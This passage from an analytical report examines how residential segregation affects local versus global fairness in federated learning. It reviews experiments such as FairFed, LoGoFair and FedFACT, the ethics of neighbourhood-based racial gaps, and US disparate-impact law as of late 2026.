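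The published results for uncorrected models mostly fit this. Ezzeldin and colleagues divided the COMPAS criminal-justice records among clients and measured the equal-opportunity gap between white and non-white defendants. The gap was 6.5 percentage points at α = 0.1 and 7.8 points at α = 5,000, where all clients have the same racial mix.

Segregation did make the gap harder to correct. The best method that worked on each client's data separately left a gap of 3.5 points when the clients were alike and 5.5 points at α = 0.1. A client with few records of one race has little data for comparing the races. Ezzeldin and colleagues write that FairFed cut the COMPAS gap by 50% at α = 0.1 for a 0.3% loss of accuracy, but their table doesn't support this. FairFed's best result there is a gap of 3.7 points in the opposite direction, 43% smaller in size, and accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.1%.

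### Why corrected models behave differently

Zhang and colleagues used the same rule with five clients. One of their datasets, ENEM, holds results from Brazil's college entrance exam, with race as the sensitive attribute. Their method, LoGoFair, adjusts a trained model to meet local statistical parity, global statistical parity or both. Each cell below gives the largest gap at any client, followed by the gap across all clients, in percentage points.

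| α | Average D | No correction | Local fairness only | Global fairness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 20.3 / 19.5 | 2.4 / 4.7 | 5.7 / 1.4 | 2.8 / 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 18.9 / 18.1 | 1.3 / 4.2 | 5.5 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 18.5 / 17.5 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 2.3 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Without correction, the local and global gaps are almost equal at every α, as expected from the argument about random records. After correcting only for local fairness, the global gap is about twice the local one at α = 0.5, and the two are nearly equal at α = 100.

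The difference arises because LoGoFair sets a separate cut-off for each race at each client. To lose the least accuracy, a client gives both races a high rate of positive predictions if most of its students scored well, and a low rate if most scored badly. If the two races have different average scores, each client's rate will depend on its racial mix, and the central formula from Duan and colleagues then produces a global gap. This part of the experiment does imitate a segregated city, though the places differ only because of who lives there. Meeting both criteria reduced accuracy only slightly, from 72.7% to 71.1% at α = 0.5.

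In the same comparison, FCFL, an earlier method that trains for local fairness, had a largest local gap of 9.0 points on the exam data at α = 0.5 but a global gap of 18.4. A single shared model can't produce a global gap that much larger than its largest local gap when records are assigned to clients at random, unless the samples are tiny. Perhaps the clients ended up with different versions of the model, or the split differed from its description. Until the cause is known, the result is weak evidence that training for local fairness leaves a global gap.

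### One group for each client

The 40-client tests by Papadaki and colleagues range from no segregation to complete segregation. D between any two groups is 0 when every client has the same mix of groups and 1 when each client has only one group. In an intermediate setting, each client has some of the groups.

The one-group setting divides people more sharply than residential segregation could. In the employment data, the six groups combine three racial categories with having a job or not, so a client might hold only unemployed Black people. Knowing a person's client then reveals both their race and the outcome the model should predict.

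The result Papadaki and colleagues proved about training for the worst-served client assumes that each group's data have the same distribution at every client, as they do under the Dirichlet rule. Such training can change how much weight each race gets only within the range of the clients' racial mixes. In the example city, putting all the weight on North makes the training data 80% Black, putting it all on South makes them 20% Black, and weighting both can produce any proportion in between. If the mix that most helps the worst-served race is within that range, the method will find it, but if that mix is 90% Black, the method can't reach it.

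D doesn't measure this range. Suppose 980 of the city's residents use one clinic, half of them Black and half white, while ten Black residents use a second clinic and ten white residents use a third. D is only 0.02, but the weighting can reach any mix from all Black to all white. For this kind of training, the most lopsided client matters more than the average one, though ten patients are too few to judge how well a model works.

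### Changing the link between race and outcome

*FedFACT* divides its test data with the Dirichlet rule and also with a split that varies the link between race and outcome from client to client. This second split generalises Hamman and Dutta's division by gender and earnings. Each client gets a number between 0.2 and 0.8. A client with a high number receives a large share of the records that pair race and outcome in one way, such as Black people with a positive outcome and white people with a negative one, and a small share of the rest.

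The example city shows what this does. Across the city, 200 of the 500 Black residents and 100 of the 500 white residents need care. Two clients with the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 would receive these people:

| | Black residents | Black residents in need | White residents | White residents in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client with 0.8 | 220 | 160 (73%) | 340 | 20 (6%) |
| Client with 0.2 | 280 | 40 (14%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |

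The split was not meant to separate the races, and the dissimilarity index for all residents is a modest 0.24. Among people in need, however, D is 0.6, because one client holds 80% of the Black people in need and 20% of the white ones. In general, if S is the value of D among people in need, the value among all residents is

$$D=S\times\bigl|\pi_{\text{Black}}+\pi_{\text{white}}-1\bigr|$$

where each π is the share of a race that needs care. If 40% of Black residents and 60% of white residents needed care, D would be 0 for all residents and still 0.6 among those in need, as in the earlier example of the older residents. So this split is a severe test for equal opportunity, though it doesn't look like a test of segregation.

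This split is also unlike an ordinary city. Black residents are twelve times as likely as white residents to need care at one client and less than a third as likely at the other. Need can vary between neighbourhoods, but its racial pattern rarely reverses so sharply.

The uncorrected models in *FedFACT* behave very differently on the two kinds of split. The figures are for statistical parity between races, and each pair again gives the largest local gap, then the global gap, in points. The corrected model was adjusted after training to meet both local and global fairness.

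| Data and split | Uncorrected gaps | Accuracy | Corrected gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam data, Dirichlet (0.5) | 21.9 / 21.6 | 72.5% | 2.0 / 0.6 | 71.2% |
| Exam data, varied link | 30.7 / 18.2 | 72.4% | 2.1 / 0.7 | 70.9% |
| COMPAS, Dirichlet (0.5) | 35.9 / 27.7 | 69.7% | 6.4 / 1.4 | 67.3% |
| COMPAS, varied link | 40.4 / 25.1 | 69.1% | 6.8 / 4.1 | 64.4% |

On the exam data, local and global gaps were the same under the Dirichlet rule and 12.5 points apart when the link between race and outcome varied. On COMPAS, they differed by 8 points even under the Dirichlet rule, probably by chance, since the dataset has only 6,172 defendants and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be too high. The correction worked on both kinds of split, but it reduced accuracy more on COMPAS.

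*FedFACT* and Zhang and colleagues also report results by race for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. These results are best ignored here because the dataset's 40 labels don't include race, and an appendix to *FedFACT* lists the attribute as gender.

### US states as clients

Dividing data by real places avoids the assumption that people of one race are alike everywhere. Ezzeldin and colleagues used 1,664,500 records from the 2018 American Community Survey to predict who earned more than $50,000, treating the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients. They coded race as white or non-white. The clients ranged from 3,064 records in Wyoming to 195,665 in California, and from 26% white in Hawaii to 96% white in Vermont.

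Most Americans live in states between those extremes, which make segregation between states look stronger than it is. Sixteen states, thirteen of them in the South, each have a larger share of the country's Black residents than of its white residents. Together they have just over 70% of the Black residents and just under 44% of the white residents. These approximate figures, for non-Hispanic people who reported one race in the 2020 census, give a D of about 0.27 between states, compared with 0.55 between the census tracts of an average metropolitan area. Coding everyone as white or non-white probably weakens the link between race and state further, because it pools groups that live disproportionately in different regions, such as Black Americans in the South-East and Asian Americans on the West Coast and in Hawaii.

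FairFed starts from the usual weights, each client's share of the records, and changes them as training goes on. After each round, the server and clients calculate how far each client's local racial gap, F_k, is from the global gap:

$$\Delta_k=\bigl|F_{\text{global}}-F_k\bigr|,\qquad \text{new weight}_k=\text{old weight}_k-\beta\,(\Delta_k-\text{average }\Delta)$$

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Clients whose gap is close to the global gap gain weight, at a rate set by β. The idea is that their corrections are most likely to help everyone.

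If a client has no qualified people of one race, its local gap can't be calculated, so FairFed uses the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy as Δ. Suppose the example city has three clinics. One serves an all-Black area with a quarter of the residents, another serves a mixed area with another quarter, and the third serves the South.

| | Starting weight | Local gap | Accuracy | Δ | Weight after one round (β = 1) |
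|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Black area | 25% | none | 70% | 0.10 | 20.3% |
| Mixed area | 25% | −6 points | 82% | 0.04 | 26.3% |
| South | 50% | −8 points | 84% | 0.02 | 53.3% |
| City | | −10 points | 80% | | |

The all-Black clinic loses almost a fifth of its influence because the model performs badly on its patients. That seems perverse, since the model would need to learn more from those patients to improve. In a city with many one-race neighbourhoods, the fallback would determine much of the weighting. The fallback hardly matters when the clients are states, because every state has both white and non-white residents with high incomes.

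In the state experiment, Wyoming starts with 0.18% of the weight. If β were 1 and Wyoming's Δ were two points above average, the formula would give it a negative weight, about −1.8%. Ezzeldin and colleagues presumably avoided this by using a smaller β or a floor.

The experiment compared FairFed with an ordinary federated model and with local reweighting, in which each state adjusts its own training data before joining the federation. Gaps are in percentage points and are negative where non-white people do worse.

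| | Equal-opportunity gap | Statistical-parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −6.2 | −10.2 | 80.0% |
| Local reweighting | −6.6 | −10.6 | 80.0% |
| FairFed with local reweighting | −5.0 | −8.9 | 79.9% |

Local reweighting made both gaps slightly worse, while FairFed reduced them by about a fifth and an eighth, respectively. Ezzeldin and colleagues attribute the failure of local reweighting to differences between states.

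Segregation limits that method. In the example city, reweighting adjusts how much each clinic's records count so that both races appear equally likely to need care there. In North, the 160 Black residents in need count as 144 and the 20 white ones as 36, which makes the rate 36% for both races. In South, the rate becomes 24% for both. But across the city, the weighted rate is still 33.6% for Black residents and 26.4% for white residents. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7.2, and the remaining fraction, 0.36, equals the city's variance ratio.

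But this would weaken the correction without making it harmful. The variance ratio never exceeds D, and D between states is 0.27 or less, so reweighting should have removed at least about three-quarters of the link in the training data. The model may have reproduced the gap using other features, such as education and job type. The 0.4-point difference is also small enough to be noise, and the table has no margins of error.

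Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, also divided their data by state, to predict who had a job. In most states, non-white people with jobs made up about 10% of the records, against about 35% for white people with jobs. A model trained on one state's records alone had a larger racial gap within that state than any jointly trained model. Yang and colleagues think this is because each state had too few non-white records to learn from. Training separate models for groups of states made these gaps slightly larger than training one shared model. Fine-tuning a shared model on each state's own records made them smaller.

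For a different task, predicting income with sex as the sensitive attribute, Yang and colleagues scaled the features of six states by 60% to make the states differ more. This is a reasonable stress test, but it makes a real division of the data partly artificial.

### The same people inside different boundaries

The link between race and place is weaker for states than for census tracts because states are larger. This is an example of what geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem, in which a statistic about areas depends on the size of the areas and the position of their boundaries.

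Suppose the example city consists of four tracts of 250 people, arranged in a square.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 250 Black, 0 white | 150 Black, 100 white |
| South | 0 Black, 250 white | 100 Black, 150 white |

The same 1,000 people give these values:

| Units | D | Theil's H |
|---|---|---|
| Four tracts | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| North and South | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| West and East | 0 | 0 |
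| One city | 0 | 0 |

Merging the tracts into North and South leaves D unchanged but nearly halves H. Merging them into West and East reduces measured segregation to zero, although the western half contains an all-Black tract next to an all-white one.

Blocks lie inside tracts, tracts inside counties and counties inside states, and merging can't raise H any more than it can raise D. For mutual information, the chain rule gives the exact amount that merging hides:

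$$I(A;\text{tract})=I(A;\text{state})+I(A;\text{tract}\mid\text{state})$$

The last term measures segregation within states. If an experiment uses states as clients, its labels capture none of this segregation. The dissimilarity index, D, cannot be split exactly in this way.

Coarse units can also reveal unfairness. The local test missed poor service in the all-Black half of North until one clinic served both halves, and the same happens here if only the all-Black tract gets poor service. Using West and East as clients instead of the four tracts moves the citywide gap from entirely between clients to entirely within them.

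Dividing data into large units makes local fairness look like a stronger guarantee of global fairness than it is. If a model treats Black and white residents of each state alike and its approval rates differ by at most 30 points between states, the national gap can be at most about 8 points. With the same 30-point limit between tracts, where D is typically 0.55, the gap can reach 17 points. In a 2025 experiment by Duan and colleagues that used states as clients, local fairness left a global gap of only 2 points. The gap could be considerably larger in a network of neighbourhood clinics.

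Researchers could use smaller areas than states, since the survey behind the state experiments also records more than 2,000 areas of at least 100,000 people. These areas would have roughly 700 income records each on average. Many would include a few dozen Black respondents or fewer, and even fewer with high incomes, so estimates of local gaps would be noisy.

Experiments with more clients already show this problem. When Zhang and colleagues went from 2 clients to 50, the local gap rose slightly on two of their three datasets, which they attribute to having fewer records per client. In a similar test for *FedFACT*, the results on COMPAS fluctuated strongly. Papadaki and colleagues found that pooling each group's results across clients helps. On one set of images spread evenly over 40 clients, the error measure for the worst-served group fell from 0.381 to 0.351 when the method pooled each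 group's results instead of weighting each group separately at every client.

### Clinics and schools are not neighbourhoods

Papadaki and colleagues motivate their work with hospitals that serve mostly one demographic group because of their location. This is plausible, but a hospital's records describe the people who went there, wherever they live, so home address and hospital can depend on race to different degrees. In the example city, D between home neighbourhoods is 0.6. If all 100 white residents of North travel to South's clinic, North's clinic serves 400 Black and no white patients, South's serves 100 Black and 500 white patients, and D between clinics is 0.8. If instead 200 of North's Black residents travel south and nobody else travels, D between clinics is 0.2. Insurance, ambulance routes and the location of specialists all affect who travels, so census figures alone are not enough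 to determine how segregated a hospital network is.

School data can also miss some residents. Suppose the residents of the example city are all children, and half of the white children in North attend private schools. The public schools then have 400 Black and 50 white children in North, and 100 Black and 400 white children in South. D rises from 0.6 to 0.69 although no family has moved. School districts often cover many neighbourhoods, and a district-wide label hides any separation between the schools in the district.

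The hospital data that Ezzeldin and colleagues used come from staff who wore sensors at one Los Angeles hospital, and the task is to predict a nurse's stress. The three clients are defined by job and shift rather than place: day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants. The sensitive attribute is gender, and women make up 82%, 77% and 61% of the clients' records, which gives a D of only 0.14. Local reweighting cut the equal-opportunity gap from 19.9 points to 6.4, and FairFed cut it to 0.4. The local reweighting result fits the idea that local corrections do better when clients are alike. But the model was right only 57% of the time, compared with 53% for predicting "not stressed" for everyone, so it had little predictive performance to distribute between women and men.

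### Letting the algorithm draw the groups

Boundaries don't have to come from maps. In clustered federated learning, the server keeps several models, each client joins the one that suits it best, and the clients of each model train it together. Yang and colleagues change what "best" means. Client i picks the model k with the lowest value of

$$\gamma\times\text{loss}_i(k)+(1-\gamma)\times\text{local gap}_i(k)$$

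With γ = 1, only accuracy counts, and with γ = 0, only the gap between the client's own groups counts. In a simulation with eight clients, the accuracy rule put the six with similar data in one cluster and the other two in a second. The fairness rule instead grouped the six clients whose two demographic groups had identical data, which included clients from both of the earlier clusters.

The accuracy rule can recreate segregation. Yang and colleagues divided the Adult data, which covers 41,762 white and 7,080 non-white people, among five clients with different racial mixes. The algorithm did not use race to form clusters, but it put the clients with more white records in one cluster and those with more non-white records in the other. Each cluster then trained its own model.

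On several datasets, clustering by fairness alone matched or beat methods designed to enforce local fairness. But the experiments measured gaps within clients. Separate models for mostly white and mostly non-white clients can leave an overall gap between the races even if every client passes the local test, as happened with the overstretched and well-run clinics in North and South.

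## Whether neighbourhood differences can justify a racial gap

Each clinic treats its own patients alike, but North's is overstretched and South's is well run, which leaves Black residents in need 18 percentage points less likely to get care than white residents in need. Whether this gap counts as unfair depends on which test the city adopts. Under local fairness, the city compares residents only with their neighbours, so it accepts the difference between neighbourhoods as a reason for the gap. Under global fairness, it compares all residents and has to close the gap whatever its source.

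### The argument for accepting the gap

The case for accepting the gap goes like this:

1. Neighbourhoods differ in need or risk.
2. The decision-maker treats the residents of each neighbourhood alike, whatever their race.
3. The racial gap that remains is therefore not discrimination.

The argument that neighbourhood differences can justify a racial gap has some force, although segregation weakens every step of it. A bank that opened last year did not segregate the city, and if it ignores real risks, more of its loans fail and more of its borrowers lose their homes.

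Differences between neighbourhoods don't always help justify a racial gap. In the example city, 36% of North's residents need care, compared with 24% of South's. That would be a reason to offer more care in North, and it can't explain why North's clinic reaches only half of the people who need care.

Earlier lending can also create differences in risk. Suppose two families with the same income each borrow $200,000 over 30 years. The family in South pays 6% interest, or about $1,200 a month, while the family in North pays 9%, or about $1,610 a month, because the cheaper lenders avoid the area. More families in North will fall behind, and a bank that studies the records will correctly find that lending there is riskier, even though the families are no worse at managing money.

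Neighbourhood averages also reflect Black families' finances less accurately than white families'. Saxena and colleagues cite a finding by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey that Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. A lender that infers a family's finances from its address will therefore underestimate those of many Black families.

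A claim of equal treatment within a neighbourhood applies only to particular decisions. North's doctors treat their Black and white patients alike, but somebody also decided how many doctors to send to North. If one network runs both clinics, its managers treat the residents of North worse than those of South, and the local test doesn't cover that decision. If the clinics are independent, no manager made that choice, though a city or state that funds both may have.

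Defenders of the argument sometimes add that people choose where to live. Saxena and colleagues reply that many poor families can't move, partly because landlords turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. They propose treating such a family's address as immutable in the sense some American courts use, which covers traits that nobody should have to change. But they also oppose blurring school district boundaries, because a low-income family can now make sacrifices to live in a good district. The two positions are compatible if families can change their address but some must sacrifice much more than others to do so.

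Whether the remaining gap is discrimination depends on the definition of discrimination. If it means treating someone worse because of race, the argument succeeds unless someone chose the neighbourhood rule for its racial effect. A broader definition includes rules that burden one race more without a good enough reason. Under that definition, the history matters because race helped decide who lived in North. A bank that passes on North's disadvantages extends the effects of earlier discrimination without committing any itself.

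The fact that a neighbourhood difference stems from past discrimination can't by itself settle whether it justifies a racial gap. Income, education and savings also reflect past discrimination, so the same rule would exclude them too and leave a lender with little to judge by. The answer also depends on what a lender can learn from the difference about the individual applicant, and on who has the power to change it.

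### A loan and a clinic

Suppose that a bank approves 60% of mortgage applicants in North and 80% in South, whatever their race. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants apply in North, the bank approves 64% of Black applicants and 76% of white ones, a gap of 12 points. Of the 20-point difference between the neighbourhoods, 15 points arise because some houses in North stand on a flood plain and no insurer will cover them. The other 5 come from a rule that marks applicants down if many people on their street have defaulted.

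Many people would accept a rule against lending on houses likely to flood. The risk belongs to the house, so a white buyer would get the same refusal, and a loan could leave the buyer with a debt and no home. Discrimination may well have pushed Black families onto the low ground, but the remedy for that seems to be a flood barrier, which the city can build and the bank can't. Fewer people would accept a rule against lending where many neighbours have defaulted, because it holds applicants responsible for their neighbours' conduct when the bank could check the applicants' own payment records.

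The overstretched clinic seems harder to defend than either rule. Patients in North need care as urgently as patients in South with the same condition, however crowded their clinic is. If the managers can't find doctors willing to work there, they may have an excuse for a while, but that doesn't justify giving the patients less care.

The flood plain changes what a sensible decision about the applicant would be, but the crowding changes only how much the clinic has to give. This distinction matters whichever racial group receives more. If North had old lead pipes and its clinic tested every child for lead, Black children would get more tests than white children across the city. Few people would object, because living in North would change what a child needs.

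### Explainable discrimination

Researchers have formalised the idea that some gaps have acceptable reasons. Conditional statistical parity, a term from Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), requires equal rates of positive decisions among people who share the same legitimate characteristics, L:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{Black},L=\ell)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{white},L=\ell)\quad\text{for every }\ell$$

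If L is the neighbourhood, this is local statistical parity. Local fairness is therefore a conditional criterion in which someone has already decided that neighbourhood is a legitimate characteristic.

Auditors also list the features they consider legitimate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test for rankings by systems whose workings the auditor can't see. The test removes whatever the legitimate features account for, then checks whether the ranking still depends on the sensitive attribute. Ferrara gives education as an example of a legitimate feature and warns that comparing raw rates could force a correction that makes the system less useful. The test can't determine which features are legitimate, and a school's quality also depends on its neighbourhood.

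Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) measure this by splitting a gap into a part that an explanatory variable accounts for, which they call explainable, and a remainder, which they call illegal. With neighbourhood as the explanatory variable, the explainable part is the between-place part of Kitagawa's formula. In the earlier example where North's clinic favoured white patients and the citywide gap was 28 points, 18 points are explainable and 10 illegal, and a correction should remove only the 10. Kamiran and colleagues worry that removing more would amount to reverse discrimination. If North could serve only half of its patients, the clinics could close the rest of the gap only by favouring Black patients over white neighbours. But this would be unnecessary if the network could send more doctors to North.

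The usual example of an explainable gap is graduate admission to Berkeley in 1973. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Neighbourhood is a weaker justification for a racial gap than department was for the gap at Berkeley, because applicants chose their departments, while covenants and federal lending rules limited where Black families could live. Services in a Black neighbourhood may also be poor partly because of who lives there.

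### Paths from race to the decision

Causal accounts represent the problem as a diagram in which arrows lead from race to the decision along two paths, one direct and one through neighbourhood. In the old clinics, which offered care to 40% of Black patients and 80% of white patients in both neighbourhoods, the whole effect of race runs along the direct path. In the overstretched and well-run clinics, it all runs through neighbourhood.

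The analyst then labels each path fair or unfair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if we accept the way it passes on the influence of race, and a "proxy" if we don't. A decision passes the paper's test for unresolved discrimination if race affects it only through resolving variables. Path-specific methods estimate the effect of race along the unfair paths and limit it during training. The mathematics is the same whichever label neighbourhood gets, so it can't show which label is right.

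The advantage over conditional parity is that an analyst can judge each effect of neighbourhood separately, whereas conditioning on neighbourhood excuses them all. In the loan example, an analyst could label flood risk as resolving and the neighbours' defaults as a proxy. With a dissimilarity index of 0.6, the flood rule adds 0.6 × 15 = 9 points to the racial gap and the default rule adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The bank would then have to remove only the 3 points from the default rule.

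Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, think that such diagrams are used to study the wrong change. In the clinic example, changing a Black resident's race to white in the model raises the chance of living in South from 20% to 80% and the chance of getting care from 56% to 74%. Nobody can make that change in reality, and the calculation doesn't show what would happen if North's clinic hired more staff. The diagrams also describe individuals one at a time, whereas a person who moves or earns more alters the neighbourhood for everyone else in it.

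Tang and colleagues add that race is not a plausible cause of a place's environment. One person's race does not affect where a river runs, but the claim is less true of an area's racial make-up. In Minneapolis, for example, highway planners routed interstates further from neighbourhoods with racial covenants.

### Disadvantage that neighbours share

White residents of North use the same crowded clinic as their Black neighbours, and a comparison of races can hide this. Of the 20 white people in need in North, 10 get care. If the clinic turned all 20 away, the white rate across the city would fall from 74% to 64% and the racial gap would shrink from 18 points to 8, so the city would look fairer by the global test because ten sick people had lost care.

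Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore measure neighbourhood disadvantage directly. They use the term "social determinants" for features of places and institutions that affect people, such as pollution or poor schools. One of their proposals, social determinant parity, compares outcomes between areas with different levels of deprivation. In the example city, it would compare 50% in North with 80% in South. The racial gap of 18 points understates this 30-point difference.

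Their best evidence is an analysis of about 54,000 breast-cancer screening records from 2012 to 2022 at OSF HealthCare, a hospital system with one screening guideline for its whole region. Among white women, those in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than those in the least deprived, and almost five years later at the median. Neither race nor the guideline can explain that difference. Distance and transport might, but so might differences in the areas' age mix, or first screenings that took place before the records began.

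Tang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if women in deprived areas had their first screening at the ages typical of better-off areas. Early detections per 10,000 screenings rose from 1,367 to 1,461. But the simulation counted a case as detected early whenever the first screening came no later than the cancer, so earlier screening was almost certain to raise the number. Their census comparison is also partly circular, because it shows that Black women in California earn less in more deprived areas, and the deprivation index itself uses income.

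They also argue that correcting for race alone can harm people in poor areas. Suppose a college admits 10% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, and that Black applicants come mostly from a poor region and white applicants mostly from a rich one. Students from the same region do equally well whatever their race. The college might then need a cut-off score of 75 for Black applicants and 80 for white ones. It would reject a white student from the poor region who scored 77 but admit a Black student from the rich region with the same score.

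Tang and colleagues use a theorem about such quotas to argue that, paradoxically, this harm is easier to avoid when the regions are more unequal. The paradox seems to depend on the college filling each race's places evenly from both regions, which requires four cut-offs. If the college uses one cut-off for each race, a quota at least as large as the Black share of applicants always gives Black students a lower cut-off, however unequal the regions are. The harm does occur in the model, but it doesn't grow as the regions become more equal.

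Saxena and colleagues also want more attention to location, but for nearly the opposite reason. They care about it mainly because it can act as a proxy for race, and they criticise fairness definitions that consider location alone, since deciding by location is not in itself unlawful. They add that researchers who correct for location rarely check whether racial bias falls. That check matters because, if each of the old clinics offered care to 60% of its patients, the two neighbourhoods would have equal offer rates, yet both clinics could still prefer white patients.

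They propose protecting race and location jointly, so that two applicants who are alike in other respects get similar decisions whatever their race and address. That would rule out marking people down for their neighbours' defaults. Whether it would also prohibit the flood rule depends on whether flood risk counts as one of the "other respects", so someone still has to decide which respects count.

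Critics of both papers could say that governments should address unequal neighbourhoods, and that adjusting a mortgage model distracts from the cause. Saxena and colleagues accept that models can't replace policy, but answer that models trained on biased records can make the inequality worse in the meantime. Reporting by race and neighbourhood together would serve both groups of researchers, and it needs only the data that a local fairness test already uses.

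### Groups drawn from segregation

Another approach keeps the concern with segregation but drops the racial categories. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while a system that uses racial labels treats a category that society created to rank people as a fact about each person. The labels are also less reliable than they look. ProPublica's study of the COMPAS risk scores, for example, used the race that a Florida sheriff's office had recorded for each defendant.

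Benthall and Haynes suggest finding the segregated groups in the data instead:

1. Describe each person by features connected with how society assigns race, such as appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of the people in each census tract.
3. Use principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction in which data vary most, to find the mix of features that differs most between tracts.
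4. Score each person on that mix and divide people into groups at a cut-off.
5. Use these groups in place of race in an ordinary fairness method.

The groups would change as segregation changes, and the method could find a segregated group that the census does not name. The method also reverses the argument for accepting the gap, because it treats separation between neighbourhoods as the reason to equalise outcomes.

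Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method, and they acknowledge its main risk, which is that the groups may not match race. Critics could then say that the system doesn't address racial inequality. The example city shows how this could happen. Suppose that 80% of North's residents and 20% of South's are poor, and that race and poverty are unrelated within each neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods then differ as much in skin colour as in poverty, so the method weights the two equally. The 160 Black residents who are not poor get the same score as the 160 poor white residents. Wherever the cut-off falls, they all end up in the same group, which makes it harder to catch an employer who rejects well-off Black applicants because of their race.

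The method also needs data on ancestry and appearance, the latter perhaps from photographs. These data are as sensitive as a racial label, and people may find it worse to have a computer judge their faces than to tick a box for their race. A court would also want to know about race, because the law protects race but not unnamed groups.

### US law in late 2026

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of race, while disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one race more without enough justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and about housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015).

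In the 2015 case, a Dallas non-profit alleged that Texas gave too many tax credits to low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to projects in white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. However, the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the statistical gap, and the defendant can respond by showing that the policy serves a valid interest. A trial judge later dismissed the Dallas suit because the non-profit had not identified such a policy.

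Under this doctrine, the decision-maker has to justify using neighbourhood. Black applicants could challenge the bank over its two rules and the 12-point gap. The bank could probably defend the flood rule. It would have more trouble defending the default rule, since each applicant's own payment record would serve the same purpose with a smaller racial gap. If only disparate treatment counted, the applicants would have no case unless the bank had adopted a rule because of race.

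The federal government has been moving towards that narrower position. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", whereas under disparate-impact liability any difference in outcomes creates a presumption of discrimination that is almost impossible to rebut. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect depends on what the agencies do.

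HUD (2026), the US housing department, proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact rules. It argues that courts should interpret the Fair Housing Act, and that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then have to judge disparate-impact claims without the department's framework. The proposal was still not final in late April, and the Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Comment on NPRM Rescinding HUD Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) opposes it. According to Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), housing providers still face these claims whether or not HUD deletes the rules, because the 2015 precedent stands.

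Credit law has changed more. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April, the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau's reason is that the act lacks the language about effects found in other civil rights statutes. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. The older rule relied on committee reports from the 1970s, in which Congress cited *Griggs* as a guide. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* supports the change on the grounds that it reduces uncertainty that discourages new lending programmes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule and that it takes effect on 21 July 2026.

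Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, but it doesn't cover car loans. The bureau's earlier cases against car lenders, in which it estimated customers' race from names and addresses, relied on the credit act.

The rule also limits the ban on discouraging applicants to statements that show an intention to discriminate. Rouzer (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release, that the older ban had stopped lenders from keeping branches and advertising out of Black communities. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers, whose lawyers include the center, sued to overturn the rule. Odette Williamson, who directs the center's racial justice work, said that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in financial products that use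 AI. The suit was the second over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

Patients have less legal protection against disparate impact than borrowers. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by organisations that take federal money, as most hospitals do, but private individuals have not been able to sue under it for disparate impact since 2001. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Duan and colleagues' claim that US law requires a hospital network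 to be fair across all its patients is therefore weaker than when they made it. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (August 2026).

Some states are going the other way. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and lenders sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The lenders say the rule lets challengers rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and that a lender's safest response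 would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero reported it in early September.

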